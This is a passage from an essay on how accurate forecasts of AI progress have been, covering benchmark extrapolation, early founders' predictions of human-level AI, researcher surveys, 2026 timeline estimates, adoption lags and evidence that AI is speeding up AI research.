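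- the fast trend gives growth of 2^(18/3.6) = 32 times
- halfway between them, in proportional terms, is √(6 × 32) ≈ 14 times

If the fast trend continues, the compromise is too low by a factor of 2.3. It was still a fair median for someone who thought the two trends equally likely, but that person should have given a range wide enough to include both.

Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. He had thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%, but it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the odds, p ÷ (1 − p) for a score p, grow by the same factor each year. They roughly double between 2% and 4% and between 10% and 20%, but rise by less than a quarter between 10% and 12%.

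Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the extrapolation method and the starting point. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line for nine more months gives 70%. Assuming instead that the odds of a correct answer keep growing by the same factor each month gives about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But starting from o3's 24% in December 2024, a few weeks after the 2% score, both methods give only about 55%. The rise to 94% therefore looks like steady progress along an S-shaped curve from the first starting point and like a sudden acceleration from the second.

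Assuming that progress follows an S-shaped curve can also lead to overestimates. Some forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified had argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of the curve.

Failing to predict an acceleration is the hardest of these errors to avoid, because past trends don't show it. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the investigation found the company had been improving its AI roughly twice as fast since about October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Zvi notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated the 135-day doubling time, had expected research to speed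 up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters for forecasts because spending can't keep growing at that rate forever, while research by AI could speed up progress even more.

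Earlier, it would also have been wrong to expect progress to accelerate. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting a task time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The best model that month, GPT-5, reached about two hours and 17 minutes, and no model passed eight hours until early 2026.

### One year ahead or longer

Epoch's good medians and Todd's large misses both include forecasts for FrontierMath. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% within a year. In August 2025, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The best published scores that August were still about 25%, much the same as o3's the previous December, so one could reasonably have thought that progress had stalled.

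The two groups also had different expectations of AI. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they would naturally expect high benchmark scores. LEAP includes economists and others who don't expect this. Timing helped the AI Digest group too, because its forecasts came due only about two months after the speed-up that METR dates to October 2025, while LEAP's forecasts for 2026 had to cover a whole year of faster progress. The AI Digest group's success was mostly on benchmarks, and it missed revenue by nearly half.

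One-year forecasts were not always good. The 2021 forecast of 13% for MATH looked only one year ahead and was as poor as almost any later forecast. An Open Philanthropy study of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Still, most of the good forecasts in this record looked about a year ahead, while three-year forecasts from 2022 gave low probabilities to all four AI results.

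A mistaken growth rate would produce this pattern. If the real doubling time is 3.6 months and a forecaster assumes 7, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 30 after three. The error in the date stays a constant share of the forecast horizon, because each milestone arrives in about half the expected time. A milestone forecast to take one year arrives about six months early, and one forecast to take ten years arrives about five years early.

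Short-range accuracy has not yet helped researchers identify whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance.

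## Dates for human-level AI, and what past forecasts say about them

People have been naming dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, usually decades ahead, so the oldest of these forecasts are long overdue.

### The founders' dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, although some of Simon's colleagues had thought that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought.

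Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources, thinks people exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including manual work in rough surroundings, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. This makes his forecast about employment more moderate, but 1980 was still far too early for machines to be capable of any human work.

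In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article has obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". He later said that around 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that it would take four to four hundred years.

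The British mathematician I. J. Good gave unusually exact dates and kept revising them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to start designing better machines in 1978, with explosive results for science. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, a slippage rate of two years per year.

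The founders were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked when computers would show adult human intelligence:

- 27% said within 20 years
- 32% said in 20 to 50 years
- 42% said in more than 50 years

The first group was clearly wrong. The second was also wrong, unless the language models of 2022 count as human-level AI, and nothing has yet contradicted the third.

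According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was about expert systems, programs that applied rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. He knows of no further expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. The old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away therefore fits the 1960s much better than the decades that followed.

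### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

Some data supports the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern called Platt's law, in which the predicted date for human-level AI is always about thirty years away. Such a date is interesting because it falls within the audience's lifetime, but the forecaster's career will probably be over by then.

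AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, reanalysed Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, except for the answers to Michie's survey. Predictions from before and after 2000 looked similar.

The collection can't show what the whole field believed. About 70% of the predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. It leaves out researchers who thought the question too distant to answer.

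### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and, separately, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined answers imply an even chance, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. The first set of dates comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

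| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 19 years earlier in eight years, a slippage rate of about −2.4. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Revisions in one direction suggest bias, as in the speech surveys, so the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 were probably too pessimistic.

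Smaller shifts in the forecast dates mean little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey, researchers who were new to the survey gave 2060, almost the same date as respondents gave in 2016. But people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Since one group's date can move 14 years while another's barely changes, the five-year difference between the last two surveys' forecasts could easily be noise.

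How far the forecast dates have moved over the long run also depends on the starting point. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. The 2042 date from December 2024 falls inside that range. Some respondents came from conferences on general AI, so they may have been more hopeful than most researchers.

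Answers to the two questions are also inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents put it 77 years later in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. These gaps are much larger than any change in the date for tasks. Alexander thinks many respondents had never considered the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, which seems likely.

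It is also hard to tell which way the choice of respondents biases the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, warns that people who go into AI research may be optimistic about it. But only about 10% of those invited answered in 2024, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less, were probably underrepresented. Those researchers might well have given earlier dates.

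### Near and distant milestones

The same surveys include questions about specific tasks, some of which AI systems have now done. In early 2023 Alexander scored the 2016 answers and found them excellent. The respondents' dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six others. Only one result, on the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside their 90% range.

The 2022 answers to the same questions were much less accurate. AI did nine of the tasks before the median dates respondents gave, eight of them so early that respondents had put the chance below 10%. AI had already done some of them before the survey. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT did five more about three months after the survey, though respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

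Alexander suspects that people give a similar number of years for a task of a given apparent difficulty, no matter when they are asked. If respondents always say "about six years" for a moderately hard task, they will look very skilled when asked six years before it happens and foolish when asked just before. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date slipped by three years, a slippage rate of 0.5 years per year.

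The table's dates for truck driving and surgery come from Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from Alexander. The 2016 survey's own paper gives slightly later dates for translation (2024) and school essays (2026), because it combined the answers differently.

| Task | 2016 date | 2022 date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Robots can fold it, but more slowly |
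| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | About 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2022–23 |
| Write simple sorting programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Drive trucks | 2027 | – | Driverless on some highways since 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | – | Not yet |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

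These results appear to fit Amara's law, but subject matter explains them at least as well. Near dates were roughly right or too early, and two distant ones were 26 and 40 years too late. Surgery isn't due until the 2050s, so it can't yet count against the law. Both of the achievements that came very early are in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer and an AI system can practise millions of times. Laundry has no such shortcut, because a robot has to handle real cloth.

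The respondents also ordered the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 respondents expected machines to do a task and how soon machines did it. This is a problem for forecasting human-level AI, because its date depends on the last task that machines learn to do, and researchers would have to know which task that is.

### A Millennium problem, decades early

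The largest recorded error in the 2024 survey is also about mathematics. Respondents expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around mid-century, but it solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years later.

Other forecasters did only slightly better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

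The median date by which 17 forecasters on Metaculus expect AI to solve a Millennium Problem is December 2035, with about a 27% chance before 2030 (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?*, 2024). For a solution to count, the AI system must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result, so the question's date can fall well after the proof.

One result can't show that a 10% probability was wrong. Six Millennium problems were open and solving any one would have counted, which made the question easier than it sounds. Mathematicians were also close to solving this one. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "everyone agreed that this would be the next one that got solved." A survey respondent who worked on image recognition is unlikely to have known that. But forecasters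 had also given low probabilities to the Olympiad gold medal and to high scores on mathematics benchmarks, and each such miss makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

### Dates given in 2026

Recent dates for human-level AI run from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The experts' median date was 2050. Excluding most physical work should make the date earlier, but requiring the experts to agree could add years.

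Metaculus users expect human-level AI sooner. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* gave their date for the first general AI system as 2031. In March 2026, ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* gave it as about November 2033. Metaculus has an easier and a harder version of the question, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they are, the date slipped by more than two years while AI was improving faster than most people had forecast.

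In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that general AI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. Cybernews defined general AI as able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, which is a lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which requires every task. Of the same respondents, 52% thought that general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of them must expect that breakthrough within five years.

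The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote *AI 2027*. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so capable that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best ones but no AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress among them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that they all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

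Earlier that year, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That milestone is easier, since it only requires that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against treating 2027 as the expected date when the evidence is so noisy.

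### Discounting today's dates for past failures

The obvious lesson from Simon and Good is to push today's dates back. Suppose that, from 1960 on, human-level AI had really had an even chance of arriving within the next twenty years. The chance of waiting 66 years without it would be:

0.5^(66 ÷ 20) ≈ 10%

So the twenty-year forecasts were probably too early even when people made them, and not just unlucky. Company leaders still make this mistake. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, and four had failed. One of the four was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the predictions that get the most attention, though, and those are unlikely to be the most careful.

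Applying a general discount to AI forecasts is a problem because the forecasters have changed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how academic researchers became wary of prediction after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for overpromising. The AI Impacts surveys are largely of these academics, and their dates for mathematics and language proved too late. Adding a few decades to the 2016 dates because Simon had been wrong would have made them less accurate. Todd found that most recent forecasters had expected too little progress, and that only company leaders had expected slightly too much.

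If delays are proportional to the forecast horizon, a discount also moves near dates much less than distant ones. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he expected. If the AI Futures Project is wrong by the same factor, its forecast for the end of 2027 becomes one for 2031, while the 2024 survey's date moves from 2042 to the 2090s. There is no reason to think that four is the right factor, and Good's 1962 forecast is already late by at least that much. But a fourfold delay would still bring a superhuman AI researcher within five years, which is relevant to anyone who dismisses the 2027 date because of the forecasts made in the 1960s.

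The failed forecasts of human-level AI are a reason to be less confident in any predicted date. I. J. Good gave ranges, and the last of them ended in 2004 without human-level AI. But these failures don't show whether a careful forecast made in 2026 is more likely to be too early or too late.

### How wide the range should be

If we don't know whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, a distant date should have a wide range on both sides. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and estimated a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The headline date of 2047, which is based on the same answers, does not show how wide this range is.

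Even that range may be too narrow. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 50% date was about 32 years away and the 90% date, 2075, was about 62 years away, or 1.9 times as far. The RAND panels' ratio was similar, at 1.8, and proved far too small.

The spread of a panel's best guesses is an especially poor substitute for a range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the two halves are independent, their variances add:

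total spread = √(1 + 1) × spread between experts ≈ 1.4 × spread between experts

The full range is therefore about 40% wider than the spread of the experts' median answers, assuming the experts are right about how uncertain they are.

The RAND panels' missed forecasts and those for lunar bases and translation machines were nearly all too early. This supports a longer range on the late side for human-level AI, because delays have no upper limit. But the 2016 survey shows that forecasts of distant dates can also be decades too late, so near dates need real probability as well.

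A better objection is that a very wide range is useless. McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years was never going to be wrong, but it could not have helped anyone plan. Forecasters can fix this by stating how probability is spread within the range. For example, someone can consistently give human-level AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 20% chance of not arriving before 2080. A government can act on the first figure, and later evidence can show that either was unreasonable. Forecasters should also narrow the range when there is a measured trend to extend, as there now is for software tasks but not for surgery.

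### Radiologists and slow adoption

AI may also become capable by the forecast date but not be widely adopted until much later. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which distinguishes between improving AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy. They expect the last two to take decades because both depend on regulation, reliability and the reorganisation of work. Their main precedent is electricity, which did little for factories' productivity until owners redesigned the buildings around electric motors, about forty years after the technology was ready.

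The best-known example in AI is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed.

How badly Hinton's forecast missed depends on which of his claims is judged. In January 2020 Google researchers reported that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in X-rays. For that one task, the result came within Hinton's five years. But his advice to stop training radiologists would have been harmful. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and radiologists' pay had risen sharply in the previous decade. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too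 broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He considered himself wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton made a good forecast about AI reading scans, but he treated that task as the radiologist's whole job. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to order and perform procedures. A system trained on one kind of image may fail on another hospital's equipment, and someone has to be legally responsible for the diagnosis. When scans become cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them.

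Economists expect a similar lag in the whole economy. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey, led by Ezra Karger, of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the scenario of rapid AI progress, only the AI specialists expected American growth to exceed 4% a year. The other groups therefore thought AI could become extremely capable by 2030 without transforming the economy by then.

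Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. The two differ less about benchmark scores than about whether high scores lead to wide effects outside AI research.

Adoption lags vary widely, which weakens the adoption argument. Free web translation spread while its quality was still poor, and video calling went little used for decades and then spread in weeks. Most AI products run on phones and computers that people already own, which removes one of the usual delays. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 97% of chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect adoption to rise within a year, and 69% expect meaningful productivity gains.

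The argument is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company that builds a useful research system can use it the same day, without having to find a customer, meet a hospital's requirements or wait for a court to decide who is liable. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore affect the speed of progress long before most offices had changed.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

If AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, the record of other technologies may be a poor guide to what happens next, because chess programs and translation machines did not help build their successors.

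The main evidence is METR's investigation at Anthropic, which estimates that the pace has doubled and that about 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone (close to 2^0.8), which they calculate is five months ahead of the acceleration in *AI 2027*.

An invented example shows why acceleration matters so much to the date. Suppose that human-level AI requires ten more years of progress at the historical pace, and that the present pace is twice that:

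| What happens to the pace | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2.2 |
| Stays at twice the historical rate | 5 |
| Returns to the historical rate after two years | 8 |

All three start from the same measurement. The forecaster has to know how the pace will change, and a few months of data can't show that.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. If progress continues at its recent pace, their estimate is the second half of 2027. Extending staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold acceleration, gives February 2027.

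Most of the methods behind these dates use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, some of which is still secret, so the agreement between the dates is less reassuring than it seems. According to Mother Jones, METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. The magazine also reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say exactly how much.

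The model's record is also mixed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. The researchers couldn't say with confidence why it had been wrong. They adjusted the model to fit the new data, which is reasonable, but the adjusted model has not yet made a prediction that anyone can check. Cotra's upward revision earlier in the year shows that updating on one surprising measurement can make a forecast worse.

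This argument is old. Good described machines designing better machines in 1959 and expected the resulting explosion by 1978. Sceptics can therefore class the idea with other failed AI forecasts, but that seems hasty, because Good had no working system and no measurement of its effect, whereas METR measured a speed-up that was already under way. Good's failure does show that identifying a sound mechanism isn't enough to predict a date. We can't use the past to estimate how quickly the remaining problems will be solved, because nobody has seen a technology take over its own development before.

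This is a reason to doubt long dates as well as short ones. Someone who forecasts 2050 by extending the pace of 2016 to 2024 assumes that the acceleration will stop or fade. That may happen, but the forecaster should give a reason to expect it.

### Money, computing power and politics

Funding cuts are one of several things that could make it fade, as they have before. In the 1970s the US defence research agency cut its spending on AI, and after a critical report the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how much these cuts mattered, since other funding grew soon afterwards.

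Unlike lunar base projects, AI companies now have large revenues, but they are spending in the expectation of much larger ones. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises a Stanford-based panel's five-yearly review of the field. The panel reports fears of a financial bubble. It also finds that training on ever more data with ever more computing power, the method behind most recent progress, is running into shortages of both. Companies have responded by using more computing power while a model is answering, which also needs chips and electricity.

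The effect on dates can be large. Suppose that a milestone needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today. If the supply grows fourfold a year, that takes:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5 years

If computing power only doubles each year, reaching the amount needed would take ten years. Better methods could reduce that amount, and AI systems may find them, but researchers still have to test new methods on the same scarce chips.

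Local politics can restrict the supply. The Tribune reports that 79% of chief economists expect significant opposition to data centres from nearby communities, and 78% are concerned about higher electricity prices for other customers.

Governments or companies could also slow AI development on purpose. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Lifland and colleagues hope their own forecast won't come true, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

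The 2027 date is conditional, as the Army's 1966 date for a lunar base was. If there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the unconditional chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Political delay is less likely to last for AI than for the lunar base. A single government could end the Moon programme by refusing to pay for it, but several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI with their own money, and a lasting pause would need nearly all of them to stop.
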